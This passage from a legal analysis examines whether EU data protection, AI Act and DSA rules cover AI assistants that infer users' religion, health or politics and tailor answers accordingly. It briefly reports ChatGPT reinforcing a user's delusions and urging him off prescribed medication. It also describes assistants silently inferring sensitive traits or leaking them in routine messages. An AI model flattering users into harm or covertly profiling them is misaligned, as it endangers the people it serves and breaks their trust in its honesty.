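Demographic and socioeconomic attributes were easier to infer, at 80.4% on the first guess, because people tend to state their age or marital status. These figures probably overstate what a model could learn about health from everyday chats, since every conversation was about mental health. The share of synthetic conversations that disclosed a current or past mental health condition also differed by 40 percentage points from the share in the HOPE dataset, which the researchers used for comparison.

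Real conversations contain such material. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) audits about 180,000 ChatGPT conversation logs from more than a thousand users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Its central concern is that people think of a health question as a temporary consultation (version C in the answer about family duty), while ChatGPT's memory turns it into a lasting trait in their profile (version B). In a fictional example based on the data, a user mentions their age, their job and a cognitive symptom. The visible reply contains no sensitive inference, so the user has no reason to suspect that the memory has kept one.

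An assistant that can browse the web can learn about a user from sources outside the chat. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only usernames from the social network X and asked for each person's age, gender, social class and political orientation. They tested this on 48 accounts they had invented and on 1,384 survey participants whose real answers they knew, and report moderate to high accuracy. The invented accounts are weak evidence, because X suspended 21 of them and the other 27 had little activity. On those accounts, the models relied on names and profile pictures to guess gender and politics, which introduced biases that largely disappeared with the real users.

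An assistant's output can also reveal sensitive information. *InferPriv* (2026), a test set, gives assistants invented memories of a user's health, religion or finances, then checks whether they include indirect clues to this information in routine messages that don't require it. An assistant that mentions in an email to a colleague that the user keeps kosher discloses the user's religion, much as the Lithuanian website disclosed sexual orientation.

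The evidence that an assistant can deduce these traits is strongest for health, and for politics when the user has public posts. It is weaker for religion and sexual orientation in ordinary conversation. A company would still have to test its assistant to show that it cannot deduce either, because the ability to deduce a trait may be enough to bring the data under Article 9.

### Is a value profile special category data?

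None of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory names a religion, party or illness. A value profile could still fall under Article 9 if some values count as "philosophical beliefs", or if the scores reveal the user's religion or politics.

None of the Court's rulings described above defines a philosophical belief. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law influences EU law, protects convictions that reach a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Committed pacifism can meet that standard, but a score of +0.9 for caring probably does not, because it shows only a relative priority. A declared value can come closer, such as a user's statement in the settings that killing animals is always wrong.

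There is a reasonable argument for protecting a complete ranking of what a person thinks important in life, since it is close to what most people would call a moral outlook. *What should AI forget?* (2026), which categorizes the sensitive information in AI memories, places moral beliefs with religion, political views and activism under "ideological beliefs". The paper is a design proposal with no legal authority, but its grouping suggests that users might be surprised if the law protected their religion but not their moral priorities.

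A user's score for tradition might hint at their religion. Schwartz's definition of this value includes preserving religious traditions, and one item in the standard 57-item questionnaire mentions following the customs of one's family or of a religion. A company that keeps the individual answers therefore holds something closer to religious data than a company that keeps only the score. But family customs can be secular, and many people with no religion care about tradition.

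A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on what else the company knows. Suppose 40% of users are religious, so the odds are 2 to 3, and that a high tradition score is twice as common among religious users as among others. A high score then changes the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. Suppose the user also mentions a church supper, and that such remarks are ten times as common among religious users. If the two clues are otherwise independent, the odds become

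2/3 × 2 × 10 = 40/3,

or a probability of 93%. The score alone is like the name of the substance in the doping case, which generally reveals too little. With a few remarks from a chat, it may reveal a great deal.

The demographic prompt in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment performed poorly, which is weak evidence that values and groups are only loosely linked. But that prompt used people's groups to infer their values, whereas the legal question concerns the reverse inference.

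### A broad and a narrow reading

Lawyers disagree about how strong the link between the data and the trait must be. On the broad reading, any data that may indirectly reveal a listed trait fall under Article 9. After *OT*, *Special category data by inference*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, described the Court as interpreting the GDPR "very broadly", with a significant impact on organizations that process personal data. The Irish law firm MHC argues for a narrower reading in *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR*, under which Article 9 applies only when a link "of sufficient certainty" ties the data to a particular person.

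Each reading has different consequences for the four versions of the answer about family duty:

| Origin of the answer | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A: declared in the settings | Covered if other data in the account could connect it to a religion or political view | Not covered, unless the user names a faith, a party or another listed trait |
| B: a note in memory | Probably covered, because the company holds it with months of other remarks | Covered only if the note states a listed trait or clearly points to one |
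| C: a remark in the session | Covered if the conversation contains enough other clues | Not covered if the assistant uses only the remark about duty |
| D: a guess that the user is a religious conservative | Covered | Covered if the system makes the guess, even if it is wrong |

On the broad reading, almost every long conversation would contain special category data, and a general-purpose assistant could hardly operate without explicit consent from all its users. That burden does not prove the reading wrong, since the Court accepted a similar one for the online sale of non-prescription medicines in *Lindenapotheke*.

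Case law also supports the narrow reading. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court left the German court to decide whether the data "actually allow" someone to learn a listed trait, and the doping ruling shows that a remote possibility is not enough. But MHC's phrase is too strict if it means near certainty, because *Lindenapotheke* requires only a degree of probability.

The cases are most consistent if the test is what a company can realistically infer from the data it holds and combines. A medicine usually indicates the condition it treats, but a banned substance usually indicates a wish to win rather than an illness. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court in *Meta Platforms*, took a similar approach. According to Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-252/21 Meta Platforms and Others*, he asked whether the data, individually or together, allow a company to profile users by sensitive characteristics.

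By that test, a value profile on its own would usually fall outside Article 9. A profile combined with a long chat history would often fall under it, so a company that wants to avoid Article 9 has a reason to keep the two separate. On any plausible view, Version D falls under Article 9 when the system produces a label. When the guess exists only as a pattern of activations, a company could argue that it has deduced nothing. That argument is weak if the answer visibly changes as one would expect for a religious user, because the change shows that the data allowed the deduction.

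Article 9 also applies to uses of data that are not profiling. Even leaving nuts out of a recipe because the user is allergic to them uses health data, so the company needs an exception for that too.

### Consent, and what counts as public

Explicit consent is the more useful exception. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU linked it to an accurate, comprehensive and easily understandable account of what the company does with the data and why. Someone who tells an assistant about their diabetes has not thereby agreed that the company may keep that information and let it influence answers on other subjects for years. Anthropic's opt-in for sensitive topics in Claude's memory comes closer to this standard than OpenAI's notice that sensitive information may appear in memory if users share it. Neither approach clearly covers version D, where the system guesses a trait the user never shared.

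Consent must also come before the inference, when neither the user nor the company knows what the model will infer. A company could help by showing users a preview of the inferences and then asking which kinds they want to allow. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) used a web application that processed up to 100 of a participant's recent ChatGPT conversations, with up to four of the person's messages from each, and generated inferences for the participant to react to. Participants gave informed consent first, and a company's users would have to do the same before seeing a preview.

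Users must also have a real option to decline. The Court held in *Meta Platforms* that a company's dominant position is an important factor in judging whether users consented freely, though it does not rule out valid consent. The company has to prove that consent was freely given, which is much easier if the assistant still works without sensitive inferences.

The exception for public data is narrower than its wording suggests. FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a page by the EU's fundamental rights agency, sets out the Court's ruling that people make their data public only if they explicitly choose to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. A private chat with an assistant does not meet that test, even if the user talks freely.

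A public post on X about going to Mass might fall under the exception. It is hard to see how the exception could also cover a model's guess about the user's politics based on their name and profile picture, as in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, because the user never published that conclusion. The Court took a strict view in a 2024 case that the privacy activist Max Schrems brought against Meta (C-446/21). It held that Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered outside its platform, to show him personalized advertising.

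### Why the AI Act separates voice from text

The AI Act has a stricter ban on inferring some of these traits, but it covers only biometric data, which come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits AI systems that use such data to categorize individuals and infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Health is not on this list. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the Act's bans have been in force since February 2, 2025.

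The Act's rules on emotions also apply only to biometric data. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An assistant that adopts a gentler tone because a user's typed messages seem sad falls outside both the definition and the ban.

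The Commission confirms this in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It says that inferring emotions from the content of a text does not involve biometric data, but inferring them from the way a person types does. It also gives an example of a system banned under Article 5(1)(g), which uses biometric data from photos that social media users have uploaded to sort them by assumed political orientation and send them political messages. Article 5(1)(g) would not apply if the system drew the same conclusion from the users' written posts.

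When a user talks to an assistant by voice, the AI Act's ban can apply to some of the assistant's guesses and not others within the same conversation. The ban applies if the system analyzes the user's voice to guess their sexual orientation, but not if it transcribes a remark about a church supper and guesses the user's religion from the words. Some newer models process sound directly, without a separate transcript, so a company may struggle to show whether the words or the voice produced the guess.

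Explicit consent can make inferences from text lawful under the GDPR, but it cannot lift the AI Act's ban on inferences from voice. The AI Act's maximum fine is also higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with €20 million or 4% under the GDPR.

Legislators had reason to single out biometric data, because people cannot easily change their faces or voices and cameras can record them without their knowledge. The Act's recitals also cite doubts about the scientific basis for reading emotions from expressions. That last reason does not apply well to text, because a model that guesses a mental health attribute correctly three times out of four threatens privacy by often being right.

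### The advertising bans

Article 26(3) of the EU's DSA forbids online platforms to show users advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the user consents. The EDPB notes that the ban applies even if the company has a valid legal basis and an exception under Article 9, no matter who did the profiling. The ban covers only online platforms, so it may not apply to a chatbot that counts only as a search engine.

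An ordinary tailored answer is not an advertisement under the DSA, which defines one as information that is designed to promote someone's message and that a platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. If an assistant stresses family duty because it infers that the user is a religious conservative, nobody has paid to promote family duty. The user's subscription does not count, because it pays for the service. If a care company paid for the assistant to recommend its nursing homes in the same answer, the recommendation would be an advertisement, and the platform could not choose it based on the inferred religion.

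Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising contains a similar ban, in force since October 2025. A company may use personal data to target political advertising online only if it collected the data from the person concerned, the person has explicitly consented to the data being used for political advertising, and the targeting involves no profiling with special category data.

This regulation defines advertising more widely than the DSA does. It covers messages by or for a political actor, and messages that are likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum or a legislative process. These messages are normally paid for, but the definition also includes in-house activities. A political party would therefore probably break the rule if its own public chatbot changed its pitch according to each voter's inferred religion, even if the party bought no advertising.

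By contrast, a general-purpose assistant that answers a question about a referendum is not normally acting for a political actor. If a company tailors the answer to be helpful, it has not designed the answer to influence the vote, even if it does. The regulation would become relevant if an AI company instructed its assistant to argue against a bill that would regulate the company, using arguments chosen to fit each user's presumed politics.

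## Do Europe's rules on recommender systems reach chatbot answers?

The DSA's rules on recommender systems probably cover how an assistant chooses web sources. It is less clear that they cover how it composes an answer or which values it stresses. The question became a practical one for OpenAI on August 31, 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE).

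The designation rests on OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT's search feature. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average for the six months to September 30 at 185.6 million. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification to comply with the added duties, "i.e. by January 2027". News outlets gave various deadlines, some as early as the end of November.

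In its press release, the European Commission describes ChatGPT as a system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. Users no longer have to choose a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description.

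The Commission and OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines since 2024, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Designation adds the heavier duties and exposes OpenAI to fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Other assistants

Before August, the only search engines designated as very large under the Digital Services Act (DSA) were Google Search, with 364 million monthly EU users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* treats Microsoft's Copilot as embedded in Bing and Gemini as part of Google's services, but ChatGPT as a standalone service. The Commission has said that the DSA could cover large AI models if a company integrates them into a service that is already designated.

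Grok is part of the social network X, a very large online platform (VLOP) with 115.1 million users. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) argues that in such a case the Commission can act against X but not necessarily against Grok. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if the chatbot had been part of a social network.

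Claude, Perplexity and the standalone Gemini app were not on the European Commission's list of designated services in July 2026, and ChatGPT was the only assistant added in August. The list gives user numbers only for designated services, so it doesn't show how close the others are to 45 million users. If their web search makes them search engines too, Article 24(2) requires their makers to publish an EU user count every six months. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, expects companies whose assistants have live web search to study the ChatGPT decision closely.

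### Which duties apply to a search engine?

The DSA assigns its duties by type of service and then by size:

| Article | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 24(2) | Publishing user numbers | Online platforms and search engines |
| 25 | Deceptive or manipulative interface design | Online platforms |
| 26 | Labels on advertisements, and the ban on targeting them with special category data | Online platforms |
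| 27 | Disclosing how recommender systems work | Online platforms |
| 28 | Protection of minors | Online platforms |
| 34 and 35 | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| 37 | Independent audits | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| 38 | A non-profiled option for recommender systems | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| 39 | A public archive of advertisements | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| 40 | Data access for regulators and researchers | VLOPs and VLOSEs |

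Article 3(i) defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public at their request. An assistant's private answer is not disseminated to the public. On the wording alone, Articles 25 to 28 do not cover a service that is only a search engine, because they apply to online platforms. Article 24 supports this reading. It refers to "online platforms or of online search engines", as quoted in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, so the legislators evidently named search engines where they wanted to include them.

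The Commission's press release also fits this reading, since it states that Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT were already subject to the general obligations for online platforms and search engines "respectively", which implies two different sets of obligations. Some commentators take a broader view without discussing the wording. PPC Land, for example, lists Articles 26 and 28 among the advertising rules that matter for all three services.

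Article 38 is most naturally read as adding a duty for both very large online platforms and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), without changing which services Article 27 covers. Recital 94, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. It describes the transparency duties as applying to online platforms, then says that very large search engines must also offer an option without profiling. One could argue that because Article 38 applies "in addition to" the requirements of Article 27, every VLOSE must already comply with Article 27, but that phrase alone is weak support.

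Paying ChatGPT users can create custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents, and publish them for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that this makes ChatGPT an online platform as well as a search engine, because OpenAI stores material that users supply and makes it available to the public. If they are right, Articles 25 to 28 apply at least to the custom GPT part of the service.

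This would affect value personalization in one fairly narrow way. If a user publishes a custom GPT that gives advice from a conservative Christian viewpoint, and ChatGPT suggests it to people it classifies as conservative Christians, ChatGPT is recommending user-supplied content, much as a video site does. This alone would not make ChatGPT's own answers platform content. OpenAI could also argue that custom GPTs fall under Article 3(i)'s exception for minor and purely ancillary features that cannot be used without the main service.

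### Can a search engine have a recommender system?

Article 3(s) defines a recommender system as an automated system "used by an online platform" to suggest specific information to users or prioritize it. The definition, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* reproduces, includes systems that do this in response to a user's search or that otherwise determine the "relative order or prominence" of the information they display.

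Read literally, the first phrase means that a service that is only a search engine cannot have a recommender system. Article 38 would then never apply to such a service, even though the article names very large online search engines. The definition of advertisement in Article 3(r) has the same flaw. It refers to information "presented by an online platform", but Article 39 requires very large online search engines to keep an archive of their advertisements.

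EU courts usually avoid an interpretation that leaves part of a law without effect. The phrase is probably a leftover from the Commission's original 2020 proposal, which had no separate category for very large search engines. So OpenAI would have a weak defense if it argued that ChatGPT has no recommender system simply because it is not a platform. OpenAI has a better argument based on what ChatGPT does when it answers.

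### Choosing sources, composing an answer, adjusting its values

Choosing sources is the chatbot function that best fits the definition of a recommender system. When ChatGPT searches the web, an algorithm selects which pages to fetch, use and cite, and the user sees links to some of them. If an assistant cites a church charity's guide to elderly care for a user it takes to be religious, and a government page for everyone else, it is suggesting specific information in response to a search, based on a profile of the user. Pages that the system reads but does not cite are a harder case, because the definition concerns information in the interface.

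Whether composing an answer counts as recommending is more disputed. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that ChatGPT returns one synthesized text instead of a ranked list, so it is less obvious what the system has prioritized. A functional reading of the definition of a recommender system focuses on what the system does for its users, while a textual reading keeps closer to the definition's wording.

On the functional reading, a written answer also puts information in order. For example, the lists of world problems that ChatGPT gave Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's accounts differed in relative order.

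The functional reading has already prevailed on the definition of a search engine, which covers results "in any format". Lorente and Gardhouse rely on Recital 119 of the AI Act, under which a chatbot can be a search engine if it searches the web and combines what it finds into a single output. In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi note that the Commission also interpreted "provider" functionally when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. But Recital 119 concerns search engines and does not settle whether the text they generate is the output of a recommender system.

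On the textual reading, a recommender system can only suggest or prioritize information that already exists, whereas a language model writes new sentences. The legal scholar Marco Bassini argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the DSA's categories assume a provider that is essentially neutral toward content made by others, and that a chatbot may be closer to an editor. Tech Policy Press' *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* goes further and argues that standalone generative AI fits none of the DSA's three broad categories of intermediary. The designation has superseded that view for ChatGPT's search feature, but the objection still has some force for text the model generates without a source.

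The rules fit changes to an answer's values least well. In the example about leaving a job to care for a parent, an assistant could cite the same pages and state the same facts to every user, changing only which considerations come first and how much space they get. A functional reading would treat that as a change in prominence, while a textual reading would hold that a moral emphasis is not "specific information". Neither reading covers a change in tone alone, because the order and prominence of the information stay the same.

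The functional reading seems stronger when an answer presents separate items, such as employers, candidates or causes of a problem. A company could show the same items as a ranked list, and it would be strange if the company could avoid Article 38 by writing them as a paragraph instead. The argument is less convincing for a few sentences of advice about duty and ambition, which have no obvious equivalent in a list.

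Bassini writes that someone will have to clarify when a chatbot contains a recommender system, and that the answer could significantly affect businesses whose assistants adapt to their users. Olaizola Rosenblat also calls on the Commission to clarify how the new duties work for services the DSA's drafters did not have in mind.

### When ChatGPT does not search the web

Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used its search function for 46% of queries. They would also treat the other answers, which come from the model alone, as search. They argue that training compresses much of the internet into a model's parameters, and that answering an open question from those parameters serves the same purpose as looking it up in an index.

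Treating a chatbot as a search engine when it answers without consulting any website stretches the law a long way. Such a chatbot is not performing "searches of, in principle, all websites", and Article 3(q) counts people as active users of a search engine only if they have seen information that is "indexed and presented". The user number on which the designation is based also covers only ChatGPT search.

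Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a more modest argument. Article 34(1) requires a designated company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", and they think the chat function is arguably one of those systems. The Commission's press release gives this some support, since the Commission expects to gain powers to investigate the functionalities behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system".

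The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* relays a Politico report that ChatGPT's designation as a search engine may not cover most conversations. By that account, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when the user discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and said that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency, fall outside the strongest obligations. The Commission had not published the text of its decision when these comments appeared in early September.

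Snapchat is a precedent for covering only part of a service. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission designated it for its social networking component and not for its messaging. But Snapchat's users write its private messages, whereas the same assistant writes ChatGPT's answers with and without a search. The same memory can also shape both kinds of answer. A user who asks whether to leave a job to care for an ailing parent may get an answer from the model alone. If the user then asks about carers' allowances, ChatGPT will probably search the web. A saved note about the user's sense of family duty can affect both answers.

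OpenAI has good reason to include memory and value adaptation in its risk assessment even if the chat function as a whole falls outside the rules, because it cannot judge the risks of personalized search answers without examining what personalizes them. Whether it must also examine advice given without a search depends on how broadly the Commission interprets the phrase "related systems".

### What a risk assessment would have to examine

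Whether value adaptation counts as a recommender system matters little under Article 34, because a company's risk assessment must consider the design of its recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system" (second paragraph, quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023). The company must carry out this assessment at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks it covers.

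Article 34(1) sorts those risks into four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. A tailored answer differs from the social media posts legislators mostly had in mind, because only one person sees it and nobody can share it with a click inside a feed. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the risk comes less from amplification than from opacity and from persuasion tailored to individuals on a large scale. A user who gets one coherent answer also has less reason to compare sources.

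For elections and civic discourse, the company would have to ask the assistant the same political questions with different value profiles, memories and hints about the user, and compare the replies. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did this on a small scale. A company would need many replies for each setting to separate the effect of the profile from chance. It should record which considerations the assistant leaves out, as well as the order of those it includes, because a user cannot notice a missing argument.

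Media pluralism is part of the second group, fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of citations affects the visibility of publishers. If ChatGPT adapted its answers to users' values, the company would also need to know whether users with different profiles see different newspapers, and whether some see a narrower range than they would without a profile. An average across all users could hide these differences, since one newspaper's gains among conservatives may cancel out its losses among progressives.

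Non-discrimination belongs to the same group. Yan and colleagues found that recommendations shifted when users hinted at their race. Their finding covers only films, but a company would have to check for similar shifts in answers about jobs, housing or education. Recital 94 of the DSA mentions adjusting recommender systems to reduce bias against vulnerable people when a company uses special category data to personalize information.

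For health and well-being, the main concern is an assistant that agrees too readily. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation into a case in which ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and take more ketamine. This one case does not show that personalization was the cause, but Sun and colleagues found that a user's history can make a model repeat the user's earlier errors. The company should therefore test whether memory makes such agreement more likely, using accounts with stored memories as well as new ones.

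The company would also have to decide when an effect is large enough to be systemic, and the DSA sets no number for this. If each of ChatGPT search's 185.6 million EU users started just one conversation a month, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rate of 23 value conflicts per 10,000 requests would give

185.6 million × 23/10,000 ≈ 427,000

such conversations a month. This is only an illustration, because the 10,000 requests came from another service's users.

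Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks the company finds, but it does not require the company to remove every difference between answers. OpenAI could keep personalized tone and examples and switch off value adaptation for questions about elections. It could also argue that adaptation has benefits, because a standard answer also stresses some values over others, and users with unusual priorities may get worse advice from it.

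### Access for regulators and researchers

Outsiders have had to study value adaptation by creating accounts and comparing replies, but Article 40 gives them other options. Article 40(3) lets the Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, require OpenAI to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithmic systems. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries harm media pluralism by drawing clicks away from news sites.

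Article 40(12) also lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, access publicly accessible data without vetting. This is valuable for studying social networks, where most posts are public, but of little use here because conversations with an assistant are private. Researchers who want to compare answers across value profiles will mostly need Article 40(4), and their requests for records containing users' health worries and political opinions will have to satisfy the GDPR. The process may also take patience, as applicants withdrew six of the eight requests that Germany's national regulator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

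Some of the relevant data may not exist. Olaizola Rosenblat raises this problem for online games, where companies never keep much of the live chat and play researchers would want to study. A similar problem arises if an assistant's guess about a user's group exists only in the model's activations while it writes. OpenAI can hand over the conversation, the memory notes and the instructions the model received, but not the guess. Researchers would have to reproduce it by running the model again with and without the hints about the user's group, which requires access to the model as well as its logs.

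## What would an assistant that does not profile look like?

An assistant that does not profile would answer without evaluating the person who asks. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to offer an option without profiling, as the GDPR defines it, for each of their recommender systems. This requirement matters for ChatGPT to the extent that choosing sources and composing answers count as recommending. The article does not specify what a company should offer in place of profiling.

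Social networks had simple substitutes for profiling. *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* (Pershan and McCrosky, 2023) describes what TikTok and Meta announced as the duty took effect for the first designated services. TikTok's alternative feed showed videos popular in the user's area and around the world. Meta offered Stories and Reels only from accounts the user follows, newest first, and search results based only on the words typed. An assistant can't just sort its answers by date, because it has to write them. If someone asks whether to leave a job to care for a parent, almost any answer puts some considerations ahead of others.

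### What the data protection authorities expect

The EDPB's guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR explain how companies should offer the choice. In paragraphs 87 and 88 of the consultation draft, from September 2025, the EDPB set out these rules:

- Companies should present both options equally when someone first uses the service.
- They should not nudge people toward the option with profiling.
- They may use profiling for recommendations only after the user has chosen it.
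- While the user has it switched off, they may not keep profiling in the background, for example to be ready in case the user switches it on.
- They should use data about the user's choice only to comply with the DSA, delete it when they no longer need it, and keep no history of earlier choices.

The rule on background profiling applies even to someone who turns profiling on and off several times a day. Nothing that person does while it is off may be added to the profile.

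The EDPB adopted the final version (2.0), which replaces the draft, on September 17, 2026, and announced it four days later. The executive summary keeps the rules on equal presentation, nudging and background profiling, and adds that companies should honor users' choices. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) explains that it also relaxed the rule on choice data, which companies may now use for other purposes if they have a separate legal basis. The report's list of changes does not mention the rule that profiling may begin only after the user has chosen it.

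More than half of the 33 replies to the consultation came from companies and business associations. DOT Europe (2025), which represents internet companies, argued that the DSA requires only that an option without profiling exist and be easy to reach. It said Articles 27 and 38 do not require companies to show both options at once, make the non-profiled one the default, or ask users to opt in to profiling. It also saw no ban on background profiling that otherwise complies with data protection law, and said companies need a history of users' choices to prevent fraud and to show that they apply settings consistently. It argued that the EDPB had exceeded its mandate, because interpreting the DSA is up to the DSA's own regulators and the courts.

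Digital rights groups supported the draft. EDRi's *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025) strongly welcomed the opt-in and the ban on background profiling. EDRi wanted the EDPB to go further and assess whether large-scale personalization without consent can comply with the GDPR. It also complained that the draft praised recommender systems as useful without mentioning that companies use them to maximize screen time.

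DOT Europe is right that the DSA's text contains no duty of equal presentation and no opt-in. But the EDPB derived its rules from the GDPR's principles of data minimization and data protection by default, which data protection authorities enforce. Those principles strongly support the ban on background profiling, since a company hardly needs to build a profile for recommendations that the user has declined. They support the opt-in less well, because the GDPR allows some profiling on the basis of legitimate interests without asking the user first. Under a general opt-in, the largest services could rarely rely on that basis for their recommender systems. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so companies may well contest the opt-in.

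### Bits of Freedom v Meta

A Dutch case about Facebook and Instagram shows how a court can enforce a user's choice of a feed without profiling. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organization, sued Meta in Amsterdam after talks failed. Meta already offered such a feed, but according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, it hid the feed behind a logo, and people who selected it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed when the user moved to another section or reopened them.

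On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom against Meta in preliminary proceedings. According to DLA Piper (2025), the court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible for each type of content, including the homepage, reels and comments, and to stop its apps from resetting the user's choice. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court found a breach of Article 27. Tech Policy Press' *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* reports that it also found a "dark pattern", a manipulative design of the kind Article 25 prohibits. Meta had two weeks to comply, partly because Dutch elections were due on October 29. Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules* gives the penalty as €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

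Meta said it could not make the changes in two weeks, and the appeal court gave it more time (EDRi, *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit*, 2025). It changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). One working day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew all its objections to the substance of the ruling and disputed only procedural points, such as whether the case was urgent (EDRi, *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*). On March 10, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Meta on urgency and on the deadline, and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*).

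Because Meta dropped its substantive defense, the appeal did little to test the first court's interpretation of the DSA. The ruling also doesn't apply straightforwardly to ChatGPT, because Articles 25 and 27 may not bind a service that is only a search engine. OpenAI could argue that Article 38 requires it to offer a non-profiled option, but not to put it in a convenient place. Recital 94 of the DSA weakens that argument. Under the recital, which explicitly mentions very large search engines, users should be able to reach the choice directly from the interface where they see the recommendations. Recitals cannot create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

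Regulators can act too. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom, EDRi and others filed a complaint against Meta with the Irish regulator, and the complaint was still open that October. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that the Commission enforces the DSA against the largest services. Article 56 gives the Commission sole power over the duties that apply only to those services, including the duty in Article 38. In October 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against the shopping platform Temu under Article 38 and other provisions.

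### What the user said five minutes ago

The obvious non-profiled option is an assistant with memory switched off. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks that using memory across sessions should count as profiling, so letting users turn it off and open temporary chats could satisfy Article 38. But the assistant would still base each answer on the conversation so far, and a user may reveal their job, health concerns, location, political leanings or mood in a single session. Olaizola Rosenblat concludes that it is unclear how a non-profiled option would apply to a conversational system.

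A social network can avoid profiling by ranking posts by date and ignoring what the user has just done, but an assistant needs the earlier messages to answer follow-up questions.

An assistant that uses what people say without drawing conclusions about them is arguably not profiling them. With profiling switched off, it could remember for the rest of the session that the user's mother has dementia and suggest day centers, but it could not infer from a remark about a church supper that the user is a religious conservative and then put family duty first in its advice. This limit is hard to check because both uses start from the same text.

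If someone turns profiling off after 20 messages, the assistant still has access to those messages and any conclusions it wrote into its replies. The company could start a new conversation or remove the personalized replies from what the model receives. If the user later turns profiling back on, the EDPB's background rule means the company must not add to the profile anything the user said while profiling was off.

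### Four possible designs

Turning memory off is the easiest design to introduce because the large assistants already have a switch for it. It prevents profiling based on earlier conversations, provided the company also stops using old chats and does not write new notes in the background. The assistant can still make guesses about the user within a session, and the user may have to explain the mother's illness in each new one.

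The details of the switch matter as much as they did for Meta. If users have to select a temporary chat for each new conversation, their choice does not persist. If turning memory off also disables unrelated features, such as file uploads, the company is penalizing people for refusing to be profiled, much as Meta did when it removed direct access to messages.

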